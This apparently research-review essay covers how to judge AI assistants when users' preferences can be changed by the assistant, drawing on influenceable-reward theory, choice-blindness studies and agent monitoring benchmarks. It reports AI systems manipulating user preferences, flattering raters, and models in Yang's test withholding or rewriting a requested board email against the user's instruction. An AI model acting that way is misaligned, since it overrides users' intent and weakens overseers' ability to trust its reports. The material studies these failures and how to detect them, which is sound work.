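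Suppose we could measure how much he values each site, on a scale where having no website is 0. Let *v*₀ be his standard before he saw the elaborate site and *v*₁ his standard afterwards.

| | Plain site | Elaborate site |
|---|---|---|
| Before (*v*₀) | 6 | 3 |
| After (*v*₁) | 2 | 9 |

An assistant that simply delivers the plain site gets an approval score of 6, and one that shows him the elaborate site gets 9. The difference has two parts:

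*v*₁(elaborate) − *v*₀(plain) = [*v*₀(elaborate) − *v*₀(plain)] + [*v*₁(elaborate) − *v*₀(elaborate)]

9 − 6 = (3 − 6) + (9 − 3) = −3 + 6

By his original standard, the work got worse by 3 points. The change in his standard added 6. (The sum also assumes that a 6 before and a 9 after are on the same scale, which is hard to check.)

With a planted goal, *v*₁ always equals *v*₀, so the part of the sum that comes from a changed standard is zero. That keeps the measurement clean, but the oversight test can miss an assistant that wins approval by changing people's standards, because doing so would gain it nothing in the test and might gain it a lot with real customers.

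A standard can change for good reasons. The shop owner, for example, may not have known that customers could book repairs online. To decide whether the assistant helped him, we need to choose a standard. We could use what he wanted at the start, what he endorses at the end, what he would endorse if he were well informed, or the fairness of the process that formed his preference.

### What he wanted at the start and what he endorses at the end

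Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of a decision-making AI is a Markov decision process, in which the system takes actions, moves between states, and collects rewards according to a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function *R*_θ depend on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change it:

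*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

This is the probability of the next situation *s* and the next cognitive state θ, given the current ones and the AI's action *a*. In the website case, showing the elaborate site is an action that changes θ.

They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every standard the person could come to hold. The website case is an example because the plain site is best by the owner's old standard and the elaborate site is best by his new one.

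If we judge by what he wanted at the start, the assistant should have delivered the plain site. This standard gives the assistant no credit for changing his mind, even if it did so by teaching him something. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's values on the first day. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

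An AI judged by the starting standard may still change people's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his ambition pushes him to become a poet, and by his new standard it has failed him.

If we judge by what the shop owner endorses at the end, the elaborate site is the right one. The argument for this standard is that people refine their wants over time, so they judge best in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues object that it leaves an AI free to influence people. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. The first one loses the system 100 points by Bob's standard at that moment, and each later one earns 100. If the system adds up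 his reactions as they occur, converting him gives a positive score from the third step. If only his final view counts, the score is positive after a single step.

They compare the final standard with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people read several answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Because people judge the answers after reading them, a model can do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. Having the system plan only one step ahead would not be enough to prevent this, even though it would remove the system's reason to work toward changing anyone. Clickbait succeeds immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead would take account of the trust it loses.

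Carroll and colleagues also point out that good and bad influence can produce the same approval scores. The table for the website would also fit a man who dislikes swimming until an instructor gets him into the water. So no calculation from approval scores alone can separate help from steering. We also need to know how the person's standard changed.

They propose a more cautious rule. The AI may act only in ways that every standard the person could reach rates at least as highly as doing nothing:

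EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π by the standard θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one such that no other passing policy scores higher by one standard without scoring lower by another.

In the website case, both sites are better than no website by both standards. The plain site scores 6 by the owner's initial standard and 2 by his later one, while the elaborate site scores 3 and 9. The rule allows both sites but doesn't determine which to build. Suppose instead that the owner initially preferred no website to the elaborate one, so that its initial score was −1 instead of 3. The rule would then forbid the elaborate site, however much he would come to love it.

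Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings the only policy that meets this objective is to do nothing. They compared this objective and seven others, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the AI knows how people's standards change. They think this strengthens the conclusion, because choosing between standards is hard even with full knowledge.

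### What he would endorse if he were informed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a partial solution: aiming for what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The assistant might explain to the shop owner that the elaborate site has a monthly fee, loads slowly on a phone, and needs someone to write the blog. If he still prefers it, then seeing the elaborate site probably taught him something. If he goes back to the plain page, his enthusiasm probably depended on not knowing about these drawbacks.

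This standard works best when a person's preference rests on a factual mistake. It is less clear when the person could be informed in several ways. An owner who hears about the costs first may end up wanting the plain page, while one who first hears how many customers book online may end up wanting the elaborate site, even though both eventually hear everything. If people partly construct their preferences from what they hear, as Slovic argues, there may be no single answer to what an informed owner would want.

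Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that some changes in values don't come from learning. People drift in what they value, take up new ways of life, or adapt to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. If the owner has come to enjoy having a showy site, he is neither better nor worse informed than before. Someone hooked on a game may know every fact about it and still want to keep playing.

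Such cases are one reason they propose judging an AI by the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets a person's values grow but doesn't manipulate them. A good assistant would have shown the shop owner a plain page as well as the elaborate site, explained the costs of both, and left the decision to him. By this ideal, an assistant that showed him only the elaborate site did badly, even if he is delighted with it.

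It is hard to say what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and cite Carroll and colleagues. They suggest training assistants on human judgments of good assistance. But judges who read only a charming conversation may be won over by it, as the shop owner was.

### Whether the process was fair

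Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably help to shape what people want, so the task is to govern how this happens. They distinguish the AI's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how designers have arranged for the AI to present information and options. In the website case, building the elaborate site is an action, while an interface that displays only one design at a time is part of the interaction structure. The designers are responsible for a fault in the interface, even if the AI behaves well within it.

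They propose five constraints on how an AI may affect a person over time:

- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't set the person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values too far against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, shouldn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
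- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences rest.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, they compare the person's average preferences under the AI's policy with those under some baseline policy. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the AI must satisfy

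Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max for every *t*

where *B* limits the total change and δ_max limits the speed.

The assistant that built the elaborate site easily meets the reflective endorsement constraint, because the owner now likes the result. This constraint uses the person's preferences at the end, so it has the same weakness as the final standard. Other constraints are more useful here. The assistant would have violated epistemic integrity if it had falsely told him that customers don't trust plain websites. Empowerment would favor a site that he can easily strip back to one page. Bounded influence would rule out the sudden change in his taste if the limits were tight enough.

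But the size of a change doesn't show whether it was legitimate. An honest explanation can change someone's mind in a minute, while gradual flattery might stay under the limit for months. Averaging across many users could also hide influence. An assistant that pushes half of them toward elaborate sites and half toward plain ones may appear to have no effect.

Kanwal and Tran criticize the cautious rule of Carroll and colleagues because doing nothing always satisfies it. Their own limits would have a similar effect if *B* were close to zero, since the AI could then do little to move preferences away from where the baseline would leave them. They leave open how large *B* should be, how to measure preferences, and which baseline to use. They admit that "no intervention" is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For education, they suggest comparing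 the AI with a human tutor. The equivalent for the shop owner might be an honest web designer, which brings their approach close to the ideal of a good assistant.

The fairness standard covers the assistant's conduct, not which site is better, so a fair process can still leave the owner with a site he regrets. But an evaluator can check from the transcript whether the assistant offered a plain version and told the truth about the costs, without first deciding which of the owner's two standards is right.

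### People approve of things they didn't choose

Studies with real people often rely on the final standard, because it is easy to ask participants whether they are satisfied. Research on *choice blindness* gives a reason for caution. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

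Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still unnoticed at the end of the experiment, according to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the swapped-in face had, while others described features of the face they had really chosen. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the explanations for real and swapped choices on qualities such as certainty and emotionality, and found no significant difference. So a convincing explanation is weak evidence that someone chose the thing they are explaining.

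Later experiments found the same effect with tastes, smells, sounds and moral opinions. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject, but they still noticed only a third to a half of them when the choice concerned moral or political attitudes. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect. Measurements of pupil size in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggest that some people notice the swap without saying so. This makes the effect less strange, but it is still just as much of a problem for anyone who relies on stated approval.

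The swap can also change what people want afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier studies in which people's liking for the swapped-in option increased within seconds. People's disapproval can also be misleading. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through a wrong action, and this changed their later preferences.

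Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on people who rate AI answers, whose choices are used to train chatbots. Fifty participants read pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred. In four trials per participant, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

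The participants had little at stake, though, and the page didn't show the two answers side by side. They also agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to guesses, and someone who barely prefers one answer loses little by defending the other. A shop owner who will pay for a website every month has more reason to notice a switch.

Replacing the human judge with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but when explicitly pressured to change their choice, 13 models gave way in a median of 91% of cases.

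The shop owner's case differs from these experiments because he can see that the site isn't what he asked for. Choice blindness shows that his sincere approval, and the good reasons he gives for it, can't establish that he wanted such a site before the assistant showed it to him, but it doesn't show that his new preference is false.

### Assistants that change what people send

Two studies from 2026 measured something closer to the website case. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, asked 360 people to imagine managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. Each participant produced a letter urging other investors to join, working with an AI assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. In the story, the lead investor then pulled out $6,000. All the participants selected full withdrawal and told the assistant to write a letter canceling their investment.

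For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment without canceling it, and 45 people sent it. At the end, 11 of the 45 still said they wanted to cancel, but most gave suspension as their own aim. Judged by that final aim, the assistant served these people well, although it had ignored their instruction. Asking them only whether the letter matched their wishes would not have revealed that the assistant ignored what they first asked for.

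When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people sent any letter. Open resistance at least lets the user see the disagreement, whereas the altered letter made the task look complete.

It is hard to know how many people would give in like this if the money were real, because the study planted the decision to withdraw and nobody lost anything by sending the wrong letter. Some participants may have read the suspension as a reasonable compromise and changed their minds on purpose. Yang also excluded 125 of 485 completed sessions, from a period when people were finishing unusually fast. With those sessions included, only 11% of the people who got the altered letter sent a real cancellation.

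Real models have altered requested work in this way in a test. Yang had six models talk with a simulated founder about taking a company public. After ten turns, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 replies did what the founder asked. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. All 90 runs used the same scenario, so they don't show how often this happens in general.

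In the other study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote short paragraphs giving their views on political questions. An AI model then wrote a version based on the writer's own rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these versions. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

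About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the writers of the AI versions to be more extreme in their views (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8). Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that had this effect.

Warning the writers about these effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't work either. Röttger and colleagues then trained models to score candidate paragraphs and pick less distorting ones. This reduced the unwanted effects, but writers accepted the chosen paragraphs less often. In this case, developers who select an assistant for its users' approval will tend to get one that misrepresents them.

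The study measured how writers came across to readers, but not whether the writers' own opinions changed. Yang cites earlier research in which an opinionated writing assistant also shifted its users' attitudes. If writers come to believe what the AI wrote for them, a later survey might find that the paragraphs represent them accurately.

### Tests that could separate help from steering

An evaluator can compare a person's preference under different conditions to see how much it depends on what the assistant did.

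| Test | Result that suggests help | Result that suggests steering | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly vary which option people see first | People end up wanting the same thing in either order | The first option has a lasting advantage | Kahneman did so informally with the theater-ticket problem. Yang and Röttger and colleagues did not |
| Record the aim first, then randomly vary how the assistant responds | People keep their aim, or change it for reasons they would accept | People adopt an aim that the assistant slipped in | Yang, with an assigned aim |
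| Ask again later | The new preference lasts when switching back is free | The preference fades | Researchers on choice blindness, usually soon after the swap |
| Warn people about the influence | They still approve after taking the warning into account | They withdraw their approval | Röttger and colleagues, who found no reliable change |
| Let a second assistant present alternatives | The preference survives a good case for another option | The preference collapses | Not in the studies by Yang or by Röttger and colleagues |

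The order test is more informative if researchers repeat the question later. Suppose 200 shop owners have asked for a plain site, and a random half of them see an elaborate design before a plain one. Of these 100, 70 choose the elaborate design. Of the 100 who see the plain design first, 40 choose the elaborate one.

The researchers ask again a month later. If the figures are now 43 and 40, most of the effect was temporary, and the approval scores on the first day exaggerated how well the elaborate site suited people. If they are still 70 and 40, the order gave some owners a lasting preference they wouldn't otherwise have had. Whether this is steering depends on why the assistant chose the order, since one of the designs has to come first. The assistant steered the owner if it led with the elaborate design because its maker sells hosting, but not if it picked the order at random.

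The timing of the later question matters. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. An owner who has used the elaborate site for a month may like it because it is his. The researchers could avoid this effect by asking him before anyone builds the site, or by giving him both versions to use.

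A second assistant may share the first one's bias. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three companies, and on most of their measures all three distorted writers in the same direction. Two assistants built on similar models might both tend to suggest booking systems and blogs. It would be better to give the second assistant the owner's original request and instruct it to make the best honest case for a plain site. Even then, the owner may side with the more persuasive assistant. The writers in that study always had their own paragraph as an alternative, and most still preferred the AI's.

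Yang's experiment comes closest to a complete test, because it recorded people's aims, varied the assistant's behavior at random and then asked for their aims again. It lacked real aims and a later follow-up. To add them, researchers would have to recruit people with their own letters to write, secretly alter some of those letters, and hold every letter back until they had told the participants what they had changed.

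## Which findings about oversight survive when goals are not fixed

Most published findings about oversight come from experiments in which the experimenters fixed what the user wanted, so nobody could have steered it. How much this matters depends on whether a finding claims that an agent reaches a certain score, that one agent is better than another, that one way of supervising is better than another, that something goes wrong, or that people stay in control.

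### Why failures carry over better than successes

If an agent can't satisfy a user who knows exactly what she wants, answers every question and never changes her mind, it must have failed to ask, ignored or forgotten an answer, or done the work badly. A user whose wants are still forming needs the same skills from an agent, and also needs it to show drafts, explain unfamiliar options and notice when an old answer no longer holds. An agent that fails the first user should therefore fail the second too. Success with the first user doesn't show that an agent will succeed with the second, because it doesn't require the extra skills.

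The results of the shopping benchmark by Saracay and colleagues mostly fit this argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with shoppers who needed examples or explanations than with shoppers who could answer any question. When the shoppers were choosing films, though, two other models did slightly better with those who needed examples or explanations.

The argument is weak in its use of the word "harder". It is harder to learn what a user wants when her wants are unformed, but she is often easier to please. In the recipe website example, if the agent misses ten requirements, a user with planted goals counts all ten against it. A real person who has views on only six of them can't be disappointed about the other four, and she may welcome something the list forbids.

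Something like this may have happened when people replaced τ-bench's simulated customers. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, participants said that most of the conversations that scored 0 were successful, and some of them may have been content with a result that differed from the answer key. A score of 0 was therefore weak evidence that the person would have complained.

A real user may also help an agent succeed by correcting it. If the agent books the wrong date, a simulated customer may politely move on, and the task fails. A real customer is more likely to point out the mistake, and the agent can then fix it. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent sometimes succeeded with people on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, though luck may explain part of this.

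Correcting an agent's error still takes effort from the user. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the coding replays described earlier, Kim and colleagues lower an agent's score if the simulated user has to send more messages than the real one did. This seems better than counting a correctable error as a failure or ignoring it.

People are least likely to correct an agent when they can't check its work unaided, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. A cook will notice that her site has no search box but probably won't notice that the nightly backup never runs. So if an agent promises a simulated user a backup and doesn't deliver it, a real user would most likely be left without one too.

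A failure found in a test with planted goals would also be a failure when goals form during the work if almost any user would reject the result and the user couldn't easily have put it right. Charging the wrong card meets both conditions, but leaving out a print view that was planted as a goal doesn't meet the first, because some users don't print recipes.

### Absolute scores

In Zhou and colleagues' website experiment, the best plans met 67% of the planted requirements. To read this as 67% of what a person wanted, we would have to assume that the planted list matched the person's wants and that the simulated user answered as the person would have. If either assumption is wrong, the share of the person's wants that the plans met would differ from 67%, and it isn't clear in which direction.

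The Sim2Real study of τ-bench shows that the second assumption matters. The tasks and planted goals stayed the same, but the agent's success rate changed depending on who or what played the customer.

Replacing the answer key with a language model's ratings doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and overall quality by 18%, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. No single correction would make all three match people's ratings.

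Absolute scores mean more when the right answer doesn't depend on the user. Bowman and colleagues tested non-experts on exam questions with known answers, so a participant's score measured her accuracy whatever her goals were at the start.

### Rankings of agents

An error that affects every agent equally changes their absolute scores but not their ranking. But the ranking can be wrong when agents differ in the kind of user they serve best.

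The following numbers are invented. Some users withhold wants that they could state if asked, and the rest have wants that are still unformed.

| | Users who withhold | Users whose wants are unformed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Agent A asks excellent questions, and agent B shows drafts. A benchmark with planted goals includes only users who withhold, so A wins by 0.2. If *p* is the share of real users who withhold, the average scores are

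A: 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

B: 0.7*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.1*p*

A ranks first only if more than half the users withhold, since 0.4 + 0.5*p* > 0.6 + 0.1*p* when *p* > 0.5. For example, A leads by 0.75 to 0.67 at *p* = 0.7, but B leads by 0.63 to 0.55 at *p* = 0.3.

More generally, let *a* be A's lead with users who withhold and *b* be B's lead with the others. The break-even share is

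*p*\* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If B's lead were only 0.05, *p*\* would be 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and A would stay ahead unless more than four in five users had unformed wants. If A led with both kinds of user, it would rank first whatever the mix. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix can therefore trust a ranking that is the same for each kind of user.

The calculation assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same in both columns, which is doubtful because testers would have to score users with unformed wants against something other than a planted list. The value of *p* is also unknown. Only about 6.6% of sessions in SWE-chat came from users who mostly changed course, but this isn't the share with unformed wants, since a developer can keep the same goal throughout and still discover half its details from drafts.

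*p* is surely high for a customer returning a water bottle, and a ranking from τ-bench probably holds for errands like that. For someone who wants a website or an essay, *p* could be above or below one half.

The small coding replays described earlier suggest that such reversals can happen, since GPT-6 Sol fell from first to fourth when some wants depended on what happened during the session. But Kimi K3 came last in every grouping of the tasks, so its rank didn't depend on the kind of user.

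*SWE-WhatIf* also compares its replays with *DeepSWE*, a coding benchmark with no user. DeepSWE's order of the five models scored 0.53 for agreement with Agent Arena's ranking from real sessions, and the replays' order scored 0.80, where 1 means identical order. With five models, the difference is one reversed pair and one tie, which is too little to show that adding a simulated user makes a ranking more realistic.

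### What happened when search researchers swapped the judges

Researchers who study search engines have used fixed answer keys since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. They compare engines on *test collections*, which contain fixed sets of documents and search topics, along with a person's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Critics objected that people disagree about relevance and that static judgments can't account for a user whose need changes.

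Ellen Voorhees, who ran a long series of search evaluations called TREC at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the objection about disagreement. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, asked whether different judges would rank the engines differently. Her main experiment worked as follows:

1. For each of 48 topics, one primary assessor judged the documents that the competing engines had returned.
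2. Two other assessors independently judged a sample of those documents, with up to 200 that the primary assessor had called relevant and 200 that they had called irrelevant.
3. Voorhees built new answer keys by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. With 48 topics there are 3⁴⁸ possible keys, or about 8 × 10²², so researchers using this method work with a random sample.
4. She ranked the engines under each key and compared the rankings.

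Fourteen assessors took part, according to slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They often disagreed. One common measure, overlap, divides the number of documents that all the assessors call relevant by the number that at least one does. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives an overlap of 0.36 for her study.

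The rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of similarity between two rankings, is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in a different order is (1 − τ)/2. The average tau was 0.938, according to another NIST slide, so about 3% of pairs of engines switched places. Parry and colleagues report a tau of 0.890, which means about 5.5% of pairs switched. The lower figure may come from another part of the study, which covered two collections. The result also held with other topics, other measures and other types of assessor. In a similar test of question-answering systems, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives an average tau of 0.963 between rankings based on keys that each used a single judge per question.

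The absolute scores did change. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a search engine's score varies with the assessor and that the absolute score means nothing in itself. She adds that people couldn't reach the theoretical maximum of 1 either.

Parry and colleagues later showed how far people fall below the maximum score. They collected new judgments for a popular 2019 collection that has short passages and no written explanation of what the searcher needed. Two academics judged each topic, and the researchers scored their judgments against the original key as if they came from a search engine. This put a reasonable ceiling for that collection at about 0.81, and the best engines already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that an engine is missing a fifth of what people want.

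Assessors agreed even less in this newer test, with an overlap of 0.15, but the rankings stayed similar, with a tau of 0.897. Some engines still dropped sharply under the new judgments, particularly proprietary language models and engines trained to imitate them. The researchers suspect that years of development against one answer key can fit an engine to the tastes of the people who wrote that key.

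Agent benchmarks could have the same problem. In the website experiment, a language model wrote the planted documents, and an agent built on a similar model might guess their contents more accurately than it would guess what a person wants. Testers could check this by having three people each write a goal for the same opening request and seeing whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### Why a changing need is a bigger problem than disagreement

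Voorhees's result helps defend rankings made with planted goals, but only against the objection that another person would have written a different goal. Her assessors judged documents without using the search engines, so the same judgments applied to every engine, whatever the assessors' tastes and even if their standards drifted as they read.

In another invented example, engine A scores 0.24 and engine B 0.30 under one assessor. A more generous assessor calls more documents relevant, which raises the scores to 0.32 and 0.40, and B still leads. But if readers come to prefer whatever kind of article they see first, and each engine's own readers score it, A's readers could give it 0.40 while B's still give it 0.30, and A would win. Swapping assessors would never reveal this reversal, because the assessors hadn't used either engine.

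Disagreement between assessors adds variation that is mostly independent of the search engine and tends to average out over many topics. But when an engine changes what the user needs, the change can favor one engine on every topic, and adding topics won't remove that advantage.

In her slides, Voorhees distinguishes between two assumptions of this kind of test, that a user's information need does not change and that one set of judgments can represent all users. In a passage from her 2000 paper quoted by the legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery, she concedes that test collections treat a user's interest as fixed, although people's judgments of relevance change as they read.

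*On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval* (Voorhees, 2008) explains why researchers accept the assumption that goals are fixed. Differences between users and topics already affect scores more than differences between search engines do, so describing the user in slightly more detail would make experiments much less sensitive or much more expensive. Tests of agents have the same problem. Testing five agents on 100 tasks takes 500 conversations, but repeating each task for four kinds of user intention and two orders of examples takes 4,000.

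*The Evolution of Cranfield* (Voorhees, 2019) argues that test collections succeeded largely because of their limitations. They are close enough to real searching to be informative and abstract enough to be inexpensive to use. This defense relies on a record of techniques that worked in the laboratory and then improved real search engines. Tests with planted goals would need a similar record. So far, the comparison with Agent Arena covers five models, and the one with τ-bench found large differences.

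### Rankings of oversight methods

Tests with planted goals are a riskier basis for comparing oversight methods than for comparing agents, because many oversight methods work by talking to the user. An interview, a debate or a summary can change what the user wants as well as what the agent learns, but a test with a planted goal measures only what the agent learns.

Suppose one method asks people to choose between three audiences for a news site, and another lets them describe their readers freely. With simulated users, the choices may win because they extract the planted answer faster. With real people, the choices could also lead someone to adopt an audience she would never have thought of. That might help her or steer her, and a score against the original list can't distinguish the two. A satisfaction survey can't either, because a method can gain approval by changing the standard people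 judge it by. The choice-based interview's lead in the website experiment is therefore evidence about extracting existing wants, and doesn't show that such interviews would beat free conversation with real founders.

This problem is much smaller if a method doesn't influence the user before the comparison. In AgentMonBench (October 2026), the monitor benchmark introduced earlier, Sun and colleagues compared monitors that read the raw record of an agent's work with monitors that read a structured map of the same evidence. The user had no contact with either kind of monitor. With the map, seven of eight models were better at identifying requirements that the researchers had deleted from task documents, and seven of eight were better at anticipating objections that real users later made.

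The two sets of seven weren't the same, and some of the gains were tiny, but the two methods ranked in the same order whether the target was planted or taken from real users. The real targets have limits too. They come only from sessions in which the user noticed something and objected, and language models drafted the annotations before people reviewed them.

The ranking also holds when the correct answer doesn't depend on the user. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot's help did better than people or the chatbot alone. The correct exam answers would have been the same whatever the participants wanted. The result needs repeating because only four people did each task, but the fixed answer key isn't a weakness.

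### Claims that people stay in control

Zhou and colleagues present their interview as a practical way to maintain human control as AI becomes more capable. "Control" here could mean that the result follows from what the person says she wants. It could also mean that her wants are her own, so that the system isn't deciding the outcome by shaping them.

An experiment with a planted goal can test control in the first sense, whether the overseer's answers shape the plan. If she gives clear answers and the plan ignores them, she has no control in either sense. The experiment can't test the second sense, whether her goal is free of the system's influence, because the system can't change a planted goal. Even a perfect alignment score would show only that the person's wants reached the finished work. A system that talks its users into whatever it was already going to build could score very well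 with a simulated user, then take control of a real one while following every instruction.

People also need to be able to find out what the system did and change it. Someone who approved a plan can still lose control if the agent later departs from it and she has no way of knowing. A score for the requirements document can't rule this out.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. In Yang's experiment, most people whose assistant wrote a weaker letter than they had asked for sent it anyway, which shows that people can lose control without noticing or objecting. But Yang had assigned them the decision to cancel, and no real money was at stake. An agent has no more at stake in a real task than in a test, but a person withdrawing her own savings would probably read the letter more carefully.

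People working toward a goal that isn't their own may miss a problem partly because they don't care enough about the goal, so the asymmetry between failure and success is weaker for human overseers than for agents. The experiment is still a warning, because people also skim letters about their own money.

### Questions that don't need a complete goal

Some of the most important questions about an agent can be answered without knowing everything its user wants.

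**Did it disclose consequential choices?** AgentMonBench tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices so that the user can check them. For one part, SilentSwap, Sun and colleagues made 500 small changes to the code for 100 programming tasks. Each changed a behavior that the task document describes, but the existing tests still passed. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might also accept answers with a similar meaning, so anyone reading the resulting score would misunderstand it.

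SilentSwap uses a detailed document written by the user as its answer key. She may have changed her mind since writing it, but we can still tell whether the agent departed from its instructions without telling her. If the agent loosened the scoring, she needs to know that to interpret the result, even if she would now prefer the looser version.

If the instructions don't cover a choice, an evaluator needs to know only that the choice affects the result and that reasonable users could disagree about it. Sun and colleagues added a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) but gave neither priority. Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. For this test, it doesn't matter whether she already had that preference or formed it when she heard the question. But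 if Codex had described only the benefits of accuracy, it might have disclosed the choice and still steered her.

Codex revealed the problem in all five cases when the review step was included, and in none when it wasn't. The cases came from problems that others had already documented, so they show that such a step can help, but not how often.

Disclosure also requires judgment about what matters. An agent that reports every variable name makes it harder for the user to find the choice they should see. Monitors aren't yet good at judging what matters. Without the map, the eight models scored between 0.125 and 0.690 at explaining what had changed in SilentSwap. Long records made the task harder. On the sessions with real users, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence 66.7% of the time in the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% in the longest third.

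An evaluator can check whether an agent stayed within its permissions by comparing the record of its actions with the rules in force when it acted. In τ-bench's shop, for example, an evaluator could check whether the agent asked the customer to confirm before it changed an order, which the benchmark's own score doesn't measure. This would be easier than working out what the customer wanted. The user may grant a new permission midway, so the record has to include when that happened.

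To judge whether an agent reported truthfully, the evaluator compares its report with what it did. In another of the Codex cases, checks of a connection to an online service passed only because the program had reused an old response. With the review step, Codex disclosed that it hadn't tested the live connection. A change in the user's goal could not have made the connection work.

**Did it keep its work reversible?** An evaluator can save a copy of the files before the agent starts, try to undo the agent's changes, and compare the result with the copy. In one AgentMonBench session, a cleanup step risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. If the agent moves such files to a backup folder instead, the user can decide later whether she wants them. Reversibility is most valuable when goals are unsettled, because a user who changes her mind loses only the time spent on the work. Some actions,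 such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so the evaluator has to check whether the agent asked first.

The four tests can show that an agent is unsafe to delegate to, but not that it is useful, because an agent that does nothing would pass all of them. Evaluators still need to measure the agent's work, and they can use a planted list for this if they treat it as a test of listening and following instructions.

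### Verdicts by type of finding

"Survives" here means that the finding still holds for users whose goals form or change during the work.

| Type of finding | Assumption it needs | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | The planted list matches what users want, and simulated users behave like real ones | On exam questions, the right answer doesn't depend on the user | One agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers; search scores move when the assessor changes | Not shown |
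| Rankings of agents | One agent leads with every kind of user, or testers know the mix of users | Search rankings held when assessors changed; Kimi K3 came last in every group of replays | GPT-6 Sol ranked first or fourth depending on the group; some search engines dropped sharply under new judgments | Survives with conditions |
| Rankings of oversight methods | The methods don't change what the user wants, or the right answer doesn't depend on the user | A map of the evidence helped seven of eight monitors on both planted and real-user targets | Interviews can shape wants, and a planted goal hides this effect | Survives with conditions |
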